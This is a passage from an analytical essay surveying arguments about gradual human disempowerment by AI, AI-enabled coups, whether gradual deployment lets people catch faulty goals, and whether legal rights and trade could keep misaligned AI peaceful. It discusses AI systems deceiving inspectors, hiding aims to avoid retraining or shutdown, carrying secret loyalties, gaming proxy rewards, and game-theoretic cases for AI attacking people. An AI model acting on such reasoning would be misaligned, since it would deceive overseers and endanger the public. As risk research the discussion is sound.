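The nearest existing case is a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that people in such a state have less reason to take part in politics, and that the government can use the money to keep the army and social elites loyal. A government funded by AI profits might be in the same position.

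The political scientist Michael Ross tested the link in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, after he allowed for other differences such as income. The pattern held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for other commodities.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A country with weak institutions might become authoritarian and also fail to develop other industries, which would make it look as if oil had caused the dictatorship. They therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods and checked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on natural resources. In general, the countries did not, and in some tests resources appeared to help democracy.

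Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined that analysis in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and concluded that oil wealth did make a transition to democracy less likely once governments in developing countries took the profits for themselves. Before the 1970s, foreign companies had taken much of that money.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI revenue would depend on whether governments or private companies received it. Their result also concerns countries trying to become democratic, not old democracies losing their freedoms. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But even the richest oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army. Broadly replacing people with AI would reduce that need more than oil revenue ever has, so the studies can support the direction of the argument but can't show how large the effect would be.

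### When the systems obey a few people

In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, nobody needs to plan the outcome. A small group could also bring it about deliberately, and obedient AI systems would be ideal for that purpose. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has always needed many willing people, including officers who move the troops and officials who keep working afterwards, but AI could make most of them unnecessary.

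Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could build systems secretly loyal to them, which would pass the army's security tests and act on that loyalty years later. Or a few insiders with sole access to the best systems for hacking, strategy or weapons design could use that advantage to gather power until nobody could stop them. Their proposed remedies include auditing systems for hidden loyalties and buying the systems that run critical services from several independent suppliers.

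For the wider question, this means that making AI systems follow instructions more faithfully could increase the danger from the people who give the instructions. Carvalho makes the same point by asking who controls those who control the AI. He also thinks that elites who no longer needed anyone's labour would have no incentive to support a basic income. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related argument, that AI able to replace labour would entrench existing powers while giving society less reason to care about people. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth.)

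The danger of a few people seizing power may also be hard to separate from the danger of misaligned systems. A reader commenting on the coup analysis points out that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to keep those systems under control. Systems with aims of their own would then have an opportunity to keep the power, though if they handed it over, that would at least be evidence that they followed instructions.

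### Sudden and gradual replacement

Sudden deployment would leave many human abilities intact for a while, although it sounds more dangerous than gradual deployment. Imagine a tax office whose staff are spread evenly across forty-year careers. If AI systems replaced all of them within two years, only about 5% would have reached retirement age by the end, and the rest could come back if the systems failed. If the office instead stopped hiring and let AI systems fill each gap, half the staff would have retired after twenty years, and nobody under about 45 would ever have done the job.

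People could also organize politically more easily if AI replaced them suddenly rather than gradually. If millions lost their jobs in one year, they would all know it, and they would still have unions, professional bodies and colleagues to call. Under gradual deployment, each step might look like a small improvement in service. The main drawback of sudden replacement is that people would have very little time to use the resources they still had. They would also need the authority to take the work back, and a government that had just handed it over might refuse to grant it.

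Carvalho adds that comparisons between people and AI usually treat human ability as fixed. He thinks competition with AI could lead people to invest less in learning and leave them with fewer successful people to learn from, so AI could overtake them sooner than its own progress would explain. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes something similar in public agencies. Each crisis draws money and analysts away from long-term work, the experts leave, and eventually the agency can't judge the AI's recommendations well enough to contest them. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither author measures them. Sahoo's estimates of how many years this takes come from a simulation and are not evidence about any real agency.

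A slow loss would be hard to see in ordinary statistics, because growth, crime figures and waiting times might all be improving. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, as distinct from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how complex legislation becomes.

### Living on capital or public payments

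In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people who lose their jobs to AI systems should not rely on owning those systems and living well on what they produce. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics but became at best a minor player within one or two centuries.

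Millidge argues that the landowners declined because factories and railways replaced farmland as the most profitable kind of capital, and much of the growth went to newcomers. Landowners couldn't have invested in everything, since even now no fund can buy a share of every start-up. They also didn't know what a piece of land was worth to a factory owner, so they couldn't set the rent high enough to capture all the profit. AI systems could similarly accumulate wealth that existing owners don't capture. Millidge argues that if even 1% of new value goes to others in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically towards nothing.

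A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen while people got richer. Suppose people own everything at first and the economy doubles each round. AI systems keep 10% of the gains on human-owned capital and all the gains on their own. After ten rounds, people are about 613 times as rich as they were at the start but own only 60% of the total. After fifty rounds, they own less than 8%.

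A tax on the AI systems' gains would change the result. If people receive and invest a fraction t of those gains, while a fraction l of their own gains leaks away, their share of the economy settles at t ÷ (t + l). With a 30% tax and 10% leakage, people would keep 75% of the economy indefinitely. The capital-ownership reply is therefore much stronger if a government can collect such a tax and chooses to pass on the money.

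The calculation, like Millidge's, also assumes that AI systems can hold wealth. The wealth that the aristocracy lost went to other people. If the law didn't let AI systems own property, the lost wealth would go to founders and managers, and humanity would still own everything, however unequally. Millidge answers that ownership gives limited control. Shareholders already know far less than managers about what a company does, and the gap would widen if the managers were AI systems that worked faster than their owners and understood more. He recommends preventing AI systems from becoming able to trade, copy themselves and support themselves independently, and he sees little commercial reason to build such systems anyway. A reader of Millidge's LessWrong version disputes that last point, arguing that an employee who can pursue long-term goals is worth more than one who can't.

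Other readers there dispute the history. One points out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replies that this counts only the families that survived, mostly in Britain, and that most of the old landowning class is gone. None of them has figures for what happened to a typical family. Another reader accepts Millidge's prediction but doesn't mind it, because sophisticated AI systems may deserve a share of the future as much as human children do. Millidge expects people to live better than they do now for a long time, and thinks their political power on Earth will outlast their economic power.

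Public payments would spare people from having to own anything, but Kulveit and colleagues think they would only move the problem. A government that collected AI profits and paid everyone an allowance wouldn't need its citizens' cooperation the way one that taxes them does, and it could threaten to cut the allowance. Many pensioners already live on public money and politicians still court them, but they live among workers who pay for the system and expect to use it one day. If nobody worked, pensioners' security would depend much more on whether elections still gave them power over the government.

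### Whether loyal systems would help

Another LessWrong reader of Millidge's essay argues that people would probably keep most of the capital if developers could make AI systems reliably aligned with their users without making the systems less competitive. Owners would no longer have managers with interests of their own, and their advisers would know as much as anyone else's. The reader compares this to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given percentage of the capital also had the same percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them.

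This is a good answer to the problem of managers who ignore their shareholders. It does less for people without capital, who could afford fewer and weaker advisers. It also leaves a coordination problem. Suppose the owner of a shipping company asks his AI adviser whether to replace his last human crews. A loyal adviser might warn that if every firm does this, the owner's grandchildren will have little say in anything. But if he alone keeps his crews, he will lose his customers, so he may replace them despite the warning.

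Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could also help prevent gradual disempowerment. They propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully at the speed of an automated economy, along with better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. They also say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Whether people would resist

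Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would let themselves be replaced without resisting. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that scenarios of gradual replacement include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that could slow or reverse it. People notice what is happening to them and organize. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects resistance to grow because many of the people now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier workers.

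He also expects a powerful group to defend the AI systems, including employees of AI companies and their suppliers, and others whose living depends on the systems. Some people would form close attachments to AI companions, while others would resent being guided and watched. The two camps could come into open conflict.

This conflict might start before the technology is ready. Jedlička compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing make it fail by withdrawing their money. If enough people believed AI was about to replace them, their reaction could change how companies and governments developed it. He calls this a social singularity, a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological one. Countries would react differently. The European Union has strong traditions of job protection and market regulation, China's Communist Party can control deployment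 directly, and the United States has mostly left companies to manage the risks themselves. He therefore thinks the "global and permanent" loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is less likely than a mixture of outcomes.

Jedlička's critique shows that a smooth decline is only one possibility, but he doesn't estimate how likely the alternatives are. His examples are also less encouraging than they first appear. He concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed people to write scripts, and broad substitution would remove that need. Differences between countries may not last either, if those that hold back become poorer and militarily weaker than the others. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early, while employers and governments still depended on the people resisting.

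Jedlička accepts that some paths could lead to the disempowerment he criticizes others for predicting. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them. A government that suppressed the unrest could emerge stronger, delaying change for decades or permanently setting that society's course.

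## The view that gradual arrival would let people correct the goals

If AI systems replaced people slowly, people could lose their skills and bargaining power, but they would also have time to find out what was wrong with the systems. Suppose a country has 200 benefits offices, the AI system in each one wrongly rejects 50 claims a month, and nobody spots the pattern for six months. If every office adopted the system in the same week, they would wrongly reject 60,000 claims in that time. If ten offices tried it first, they would wrongly reject 3,000, and the other 190 offices would still have staff who could reopen the cases.

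Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in an interview that if AI arrived gradually, people would have many chances to notice a bad goal and change it (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). He had once been persuaded by the classic arguments in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and in essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He still agrees that a system could be extremely capable and have a goal no person would share, but his main objection to the arguments is that they assume AI will arrive suddenly.

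### Sudden and smooth progress

Garfinkel calls the sudden arrival of such systems "brain in a box", a phrase he takes from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI systems do narrow jobs such as reading medical scans for years, and the world changes little. Then, within a day or perhaps a month, one system appears that is about as capable as a person at nearly everything. Many accounts add a second jump, to a system far cleverer than people. Garfinkel concentrates on the first jump, which he says writers often assume without argument.

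He contrasts this with smooth expansion, in which AI systems learn to do new tasks each year, and individual systems handle a wider range of work, over longer periods and with less supervision. The first system that can do everything a person can do would then arrive late in the process. By that time, other systems might have outperformed people at most tasks taken separately for years, and firms and governments would have long experience of using them.

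Very general systems might also never matter much. Garfinkel's colleague Eric Drexler argues for this possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), partly on the grounds that specialized systems are often easier to build and work better, just as workers in a complex economy tend to specialize. People worried about safety could also choose narrow systems on purpose. In a government run by narrow systems, one might draft tax rules and another might check returns, and neither would need military power to do its task.

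Someone or something would still have to coordinate the specialists. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question session held after the interview appeared, one reader raised this with Garfinkel and argued that a smarter coordinator would make the collection of systems more effective. Garfinkel thought this plausible but not certain. A system might be good at dividing computing power among other systems but incapable of much else.

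People who expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities often point to evolution. Our common ancestors with chimpanzees could make only crude tools, and relatively few generations later humans went to the Moon. If AI development followed the same course over a century, little might happen until the final year. Others expect a single missing insight to cause the jump, or think that capable AI will follow once computers match the brain's computing power. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he had not found a thorough written version of these arguments, and that AI had mostly advanced through faster hardware and many small improvements. He put the chance of a really large jump below 10%, though he called that number somewhat made up.

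*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* objects that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacks don't appear in *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. It also says Lempel should have pressed Garfinkel harder on whether narrow systems that were very good at programming AI could quickly build a general one. Garfinkel had answered that AI would take over applied science piece by piece, because the work consists of many different tasks. Better computer chips, for example, require people to design the chips, plan and build the factories, and find the materials. This answer is stronger for chips than for software, where AI systems could make some improvements without waiting for a factory.

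Garfinkel accepts that the world might eventually change very fast. The number of human researchers limits the speed of research today, but if AI systems did the research, their discoveries could lead directly to more and better AI. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that change would one day become radically faster, just as it is radically faster today than it was a few hundred years ago. He gave less than a 5% chance that the world would move to this pace within two years.

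AI systems could be deployed suddenly even if their capabilities improve gradually. Suppose a clerk costs an employer $20 an hour, and the price of an AI system that does the same work halves each year, from $80 to $40 to $20 to $10. The technology improves steadily, but most employers would start to save money by switching at about the same time. Garfinkel's argument therefore depends on AI systems spreading gradually as well as improving gradually, because people discover many of a system's faults only by using it.

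### Why use might lag behind ability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect restructuring work to be the slowest step, as it was with electricity. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly forty years after the first power stations opened. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around them.

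Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are most dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It turned out to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected. Faults like this are hard to spot in a complex model, and they give hospitals and regulators a reason to move slowly.

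They also expect people to stay in control, as more and more human work becomes telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. An organization can audit a system, restrict its access and install automatic cut-offs even if the system's goals are imperfect. A system would also have to do well on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. One that took instructions as literally as the machine in the paperclip story would fail those minor tasks, so no one would let it run a factory.

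In a follow-up later that year, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They then wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that a strong form of artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that nobody has solved AI alignment, and that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore offer reassurance mainly that sudden replacement is unlikely, and much less about what would follow if it happened.

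AI may also be adopted faster than earlier inventions were. Garfinkel points out that steam engines, electric motors and computers all took decades to have much effect on productivity, but that the delay seems to be getting shorter.

### What people could learn on the way

If AI did improve and spread gradually, people could prepare for some of its effects. No one expects computers to become 10,000 times faster overnight, whereas a mathematical breakthrough could come on any day. Garfinkel thinks people who can see a trend are more likely to do useful research and build institutions in time.

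He also argues that by the time a country used advanced AI throughout its economy and politics, people should already have noticed any fundamental fault, because less important systems would have failed in similar ways. Engineers could try a fix on crude systems, see where it stopped working on better ones, and adjust it. Earlier AI systems could also help test and monitor later ones, though they would be less helpful if they shared the same flaws, as Amodei fears they might.

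Garfinkel expects the same pattern with deception. Children lie a great deal and often get caught, and he thinks AI systems would also deceive clumsily before they could deceive skillfully. He cites a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to be handling the object when it wasn't touching it.

If many AI systems were deceptive, people might catch at least one, even if each was fairly good at hiding its deception. Suppose each system has a 90% chance of going undetected. The chance that 50 of them all go undetected is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This assumes that each one succeeds or fails independently. If 50 ministries used copies of the same model, a trick that fooled the inspectors in one ministry would probably fool them in the others, and the chance that every copy went undetected could be close to 90%.

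Garfinkel acknowledges that all these benefits shrink as progress becomes more abrupt. People would have fewer earlier systems to learn from, those systems would be less like the new ones, and there would be less time to use the lessons. His argument can make a sudden arrival seem unlikely, but it offers little reassurance if one happens.

### Goals and abilities trained together

Part of Garfinkel's case applies even to a single system. Because training usually shapes a system's goals along with its abilities, he expects a bad goal to become visible while the system is still weak. He imagines a simulated house-cleaning robot scored only on how little dust remains. It would learn to throw out dusty valuables and rip open cushions to reach the dust inside.

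Garfinkel adds that the robot's makers would probably notice the mistake before it learned to open doors, and long before it could take over the world. No sensible company would sell the robot until engineers had found a better way to convey what people wanted, such as having people rate its behaviour or letting it learn from a human cleaner. Engineers would therefore have to get better at giving machines the right goals to build useful ones. On this view, a very capable system with badly wrong goals would be unlikely to appear without warning.

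He also questions the argument that AI will probably be dangerous because most possible goals would lead a very capable system to harm people. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but real aeroplanes have closed windows because engineers don't choose designs at random. Similarly, we can learn little about which goals training will produce by counting the possible harmful ones.

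The cleaning robot is easy to judge because anyone can see a torn cushion. A system that plans cities would be much harder to judge, because the faults in a bad plan might not appear for decades. Much of the work of government has the same problem. For example, a pensions minister may have retired long before anyone knows whether the pension plan was sound. Garfinkel accepts that there could be an "unhappy valley", in which training makes a system behave enough like a good planner to satisfy its makers while it pursues a slightly different goal.

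A system might also learn substitutes for the intended goal. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it did so by giving them desires for things like food and sex, and people now use contraception to have sex without having children. An AI system could similarly do what its trainers wanted during training and then pursue something else in unfamiliar situations. Garfinkel said he did not fully understand the case for expecting this. At the time, AI systems in such situations mostly behaved foolishly or at random, and rarely pursued a different goal competently. He thought longer and more varied training might remove the problem.

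### When warnings are not enough

Even if progress is smooth, one group might still get dangerously far ahead. A reader in the question session suggested that a lead of a few months could be enough, especially if the first very general system took charge of many powerful narrow ones. Garfinkel replied that people would probably automate control of the narrow systems gradually too. He argued that smoother progress makes it harder to explain how anyone would get far ahead, but he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for that to happen.

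He also wouldn't expect rival AI systems to protect people by balancing each other out if most of them had badly misaligned goals, any more than he would expect wars between humans to save endangered gorillas.

The same reader asked about systems that seem aligned until they become powerful. No test can fully reproduce being the most powerful agent on Earth, so a fault might appear only then. Garfinkel answers that gradual progress would involve countless training runs and many systems in different fields over several years, which gives people many more chances to find a problem than a single run would. This is a good answer to faults that show up in ordinary use, but a weaker one to a system that behaves well because it expects to gain more authority by doing so. Ten years of excellent service from such a system could persuade a ministry to remove its last human check.

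Another reader imagined a Facebook feed that kept people on the site by making them depressed, except when engineers might notice. Garfinkel doubted that even unlimited training would turn such a system into a threat to humanity. If its score depended on the length of each visit, it would have no long-term objective. It would also have to discover complicated ways to manipulate the outside world without anyone noticing its early attempts. The reader replied that Facebook has a reason to train the feed to maximize use over longer periods, because it loses money if a heated argument keeps someone online for hours but then drives them away for months.

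Garfinkel accepted that the feed might cause lesser harms, such as addiction and political polarization. The company might know about these harms but have little reason to stop them. Another commenter pointed out that automated advertising and share trading can also be more profitable when they ignore the interests of users or other investors. Noticing a bad goal is therefore not enough to get it corrected if the people who could change it benefit from keeping it.

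Some faults would also be easy to see but hard to fix. A ministry might keep using a system that it knows sometimes misleads officials, because the system is cheap and usually right. Garfinkel cites climate change as a problem that people foresaw but have not dealt with adequately. He still thinks we are much better off having been warned than if we had woken up one day to a different climate.

### How much early action could change

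Even if AI transforms the world, it may be hard for anyone to improve the result now. Garfinkel asks what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialization go better for people today. The Industrial Revolution mattered enormously, but it is unclear what he should have tried or whether the effects would have lasted. He lacked what Garfinkel calls leverage. To have it, a person must find an outcome that is not yet settled, know which alternative is better, and expect the result to last.

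Competition can leave people with little power to change where things are going, even when many of them dislike it. Garfinkel points to the spread of farming, which gave communities an advantage over their neighbours. Some evidence suggests that people often preferred to hunt and gather, but groups that refused to farm risked losing influence or being conquered, so no single group could do much to change the overall direction.

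This fits awkwardly with his optimism about correcting goals. A country might fix every fault it found in its AI systems and still hand them more and more work to keep up with its rivals, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Garfinkel agrees that the comparison with farming and industry is weaker if AI arrives suddenly. One community might then become much more powerful than the others, and its choices about AI could affect the distant future. Institutions run by AI might also change less over time than those run by people. The leverage argument is therefore weakest if AI arrives suddenly, which is also when mistakes would be hardest to correct.

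It also sets a very high standard by requiring effects that last for centuries. In 1833, British reformers won a law that limited children's working hours in textile mills. The law helped those children whether or not it makes any difference to people today.

### Why Garfinkel still supports safety work

Garfinkel still thinks AI deserves attention. In his 2018 talk, he said that work on AI safety and governance had at least plausible ways to improve the long-term future, which put it well ahead of most other causes. He also thought the field was badly neglected, with probably fewer than a hundred people working on it with very long-term effects in mind. But he told Lempel and colleagues that he would be uncomfortable urging someone drawn to biology, for example, to give up work on biological risks for AI.

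He compares the classic arguments to a mathematical proof with gaps. Readers shouldn't treat the theorem as settled, but it might still be true. Finding gaps in the arguments lowered his estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from an AI safety failure by roughly a factor of ten.

In the question session, Garfinkel gave a 0.1% to 1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and said this was more than enough to justify a lot of work. The risk could be much higher than this total if AI advanced in a sudden jump. If the chance of a very large jump is 10%, the total chance of catastrophe is 1%, and every catastrophe follows a jump, then the chance of catastrophe after a jump is 10%. Garfinkel did not make this calculation, which combines rough estimates he gave at different times.

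Garfinkel is less optimistic about politics than about goals. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) argues that industrialization may have helped democracy to spread and that automation could reverse this. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks elites who no longer needed people's labour would have less reason to share power. Demands for radical redistribution might also grow. He thinks dictatorship is more likely than not to become the usual form of government again in the long run.

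### Predictions that evidence can now test

Several of these claims predict observable events. Garfinkel said that if human labour became irrelevant within about ten years of the interview, something "pretty jumpy" must have happened. He also cited a test from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thought it very unlikely that annual economic growth would suddenly jump to 50% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that firms and governments will change how they work much more slowly than AI systems improve, especially where mistakes can kill. Statistics on capability, adoption and employment can help test these predictions. Surveys of use can show whether organizations rely on many specialized systems, as Drexler expected, or on a few general ones.

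The claim about early warnings depends on people noticing small failures and clumsy deception before AI systems can do serious damage, and on developers then slowing down or fixing the cause. People could notice the problems without developers responding. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on both points. They can also show whether systems in unfamiliar situations still behave foolishly, as they mostly did in 2020, or have begun to pursue unintended goals competently.

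Other claims are much harder to test in advance. Researchers can put an AI system in charge of a simulated country, but the system may recognize the simulation, so good behaviour there would not prove that it would behave as well with a real army and treasury.

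## The view that trade and law can accommodate different goals

People may not need to correct an AI system's goals if the system can achieve them better by obeying the law than by breaking it. A restaurant's cook and its diners can have different aims in life. They deal with each other because both gain, and either has recourse if the other cheats. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher formerly at the research group Epoch, argues that AI systems with goals of their own could live among people on similar terms.

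In Barnett's account, a system might do what someone asks either because it shares the person's values or because it is paid. Even a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could do a job properly and spend its wages on paperclips. Giving a powerful machine almost exactly the right values may be very hard. Barnett thinks it could be much easier to make honest work the machine's best option, because that requires only courts, property and agreements that bind both sides.

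He expects AI systems that earn and own things to have several reasons to respect property. A system with rare skills could charge more for them instead of stealing. Planning a takeover would be dangerous because the plan could fail, and every extra ally would make a leak more likely. Stealing from people would also weaken rules that the systems need for their own long-term plans. Newer systems would eventually outclass each system, so it would have a reason to oppose a custom of robbing whoever had fallen behind. People would start out owning most of the capital and could live on that and on public payments, much as retired people do now.

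The argument requires AI systems to be part of society, subject to its laws and able to make agreements, and they might also need some inclination to compromise. Barnett also says his case is stronger if no small group of systems could overpower everyone else, since such a group might not need anyone's consent. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he excludes systems that want to steal for the sake of stealing, though he thinks few would.

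In that essay, Barnett proposes offering legal freedoms to the first misaligned systems that can plan and act independently. He expects these systems to be too weak to take over the world. At present, such a system has good reason to hide its aims, because people who discovered them would retrain it or shut it down. If it could own property and openly buy what it wanted, such as paperclips, it would have less reason to hide them. Barnett would also keep technical controls.

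The comparison with old age is weak because no AI system expects to become human. AI systems could strictly forbid robbing outdated AI systems and still allow robbing humans.

A reader of the essay doubts that legal freedoms would end the deception. A system allowed to own property could still gain from breaking the law. Suppose it shares a project with people who are managing their part badly, and its wealth would double if they fell ill. It might secretly release a virus even with a 40% chance of getting caught. Barnett cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents go to war because bargaining fails, not merely because they want different things. The reader replies that the bargain here would be extortion. People would pay the system not to release the virus, and soon afterwards it could demand much more.

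### Why both sides would attack under present law

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein develop a similar idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They consider AI systems that can plan strategically, have goals that partly conflict with people's, and are about as capable as people, within a wide margin. They leave out much weaker systems, which people could control regardless of the systems' goals, and much stronger ones, which could win a war against people at almost no risk.

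Under present law, an AI system is somebody's property. It can't own money or sue anyone, and no court would enforce a promise made to it. A company has a strong reason to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals if it can get one that shares 80%. If the old system resisted, the police and courts would take the company's side. The system therefore faces a threat from people in general, and they all share the danger of retaliation, although the company gets most of the benefit from shutting the system down.

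In the model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. People attack by deleting the system, retraining it or bringing it under total control. The system attacks by doing whatever stops people from pursuing their goals. Each side has reason to make its attack decisive, since a partly defeated opponent could strike back. Salib and Goldstein chose the payoffs below for illustration, and only their relative sizes matter.

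| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. It does better by attacking in both cases, and people likewise do better by attacking. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the system with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to delete it.

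The result depends on a surprise attack having a very high payoff. If attacking a peaceful opponent yielded only 2,500, neither side would want to attack unless it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

### Why a right not to be switched off would fail

An obvious remedy is to give AI systems a legal right not to be deleted or given new goals. The owner could still make the system work almost entirely for the owner's benefit, or keep it but give nearly all its computers to a more obedient successor. In the model, a system that obeys under this law gets 1,500, compared with 1,000 from a war, and people get 3,500, compared with 3,000 from leaving the system alone, so there is peace.

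This peace is fragile. The system must get more than 1,000 from obeying, and people must keep more than 3,000, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to divide. The original prize of 5,000 for a surprise attack is enough. If it were 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides, though they would still face a prisoner's dilemma. The arrangement would also make kindness dangerous for people, because if they stopped exploiting the system and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

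The system would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Its owners lose something with every improvement in its treatment, so they would always be tempted to repeal the law. If AI was growing stronger, people might also want to attack while they could still win. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Peloponnesian War, which Thucydides blamed on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. Once the system expected people to break their promise, both sides would face the original dilemma again.

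### How contracts change the outcome

Buying and selling can also be a prisoner's dilemma. A buyer who already has the goods gains by not paying, and a seller who already has the money gains by not delivering. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 3 from an honest sale and 1 if neither keeps the agreement. Someone who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with nothing. If the victim can sue, cheating brings only 2, so both sides prefer to keep their word.

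People and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it successfully, the other might have no court left to sue in. But a court could enforce smaller deals. For example, a system might design a vaccine in return for a month's use of a data centre, and then make another deal the following month.

For this to work, AI systems would need the legal rights to make contracts, own what they earned and sue people who damaged them or their property, all of which corporations already have. Without property rights, a system's owner could take its pay, and without the right to sue, people could threaten to destroy the system unless it accepted bad terms.

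Each honest deal earns each side only 3, compared with 5,000 from a surprise attack, but the sides can trade repeatedly and attack only once. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001. Trade also makes both sides richer, whereas the right not to be switched off helps the system at people's expense. Both sides would therefore have a reason to keep the law that made trade possible.

The rights would still not guarantee peace. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by waiting, so fear alone could start a war. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while people could still control AI systems and keep everything the systems produced. Giving up some of that profit would be a costly sign that people meant to cooperate.

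They support the general idea with evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and conflict found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. This evidence concerns people, who usually need things from one another, so it is weak evidence of how a machine would treat people it no longer needed.

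### When trade is worth more than victory

The figure of 1,667 deals depends on counting a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that allowing for impatience would generally just mean that peace required more deals, but that is true only if both sides are patient enough. Suppose each side values the next deal at a fraction *d* of the present one. An endless series of deals worth 3 each is then worth 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If the two sides make a deal every day, they can discount the future by nearly 20% a year and still meet that condition. If they make one deal a year, they would need to be extraordinarily patient, discounting the future by less than 0.06% a year.

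The same reasoning gives a simple test. Let *g* be a side's yearly gain from trade and *d* the value it puts on next year's gain compared with this year's. Let *W* be the value of attacking, after allowing for the cost of war and the chance of losing. Peace pays if

g/(1 − d) > W

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Yearly gain from trade (g) | Value put on next year (d) | Value of attacking (W) | Value of trade | Better choice |
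|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 30 | 40 | Peace |
| 1 | 0.95 | 30 | 20 | Conflict |
| 2 | 0.90 | 30 | 20 | Conflict |
| 2 | 0.95 | 45 | 40 | Conflict |

In the first two rows, a side that puts off a victory worth 30 for a year loses 5% of its value, or 1.5, so trade has to bring in more than 1.5 a year to make waiting worthwhile. The third row could describe a system that values future trade less because it expects newer systems to drive it out of business before long. Barnett expects ageing to make AI systems respect property, but it could also make them impatient. In the fourth row, better weapons or better odds have made an attack more attractive.

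Trade can keep the peace only if both sides gain enough from it. People might gain enormously from AI systems that cured their diseases, while the systems gained almost nothing from people. People could offer to pay more, but beyond a certain point they would be paying the systems not to harm them.

AI systems that could replace human workers in many jobs would probably gain less from trading with people. They would start with nothing, so at first they would have to get computers, land and electricity from people. Salib and Goldstein point out that this trade would last only until those resources had changed hands. After that, comparative advantage might still give AI systems a reason to hire people, even for jobs the systems do better, because it would free the systems for more valuable work. But Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human work loses its value to AI.

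People could try to make the trade last by leasing their land and computers instead of selling them. An AI system would then pay rent every year, and it might benefit from the lease as long as it had no other way to get the property. But it could also stop paying rent by seizing the property, so it would gain more from attacking if the rent were higher.

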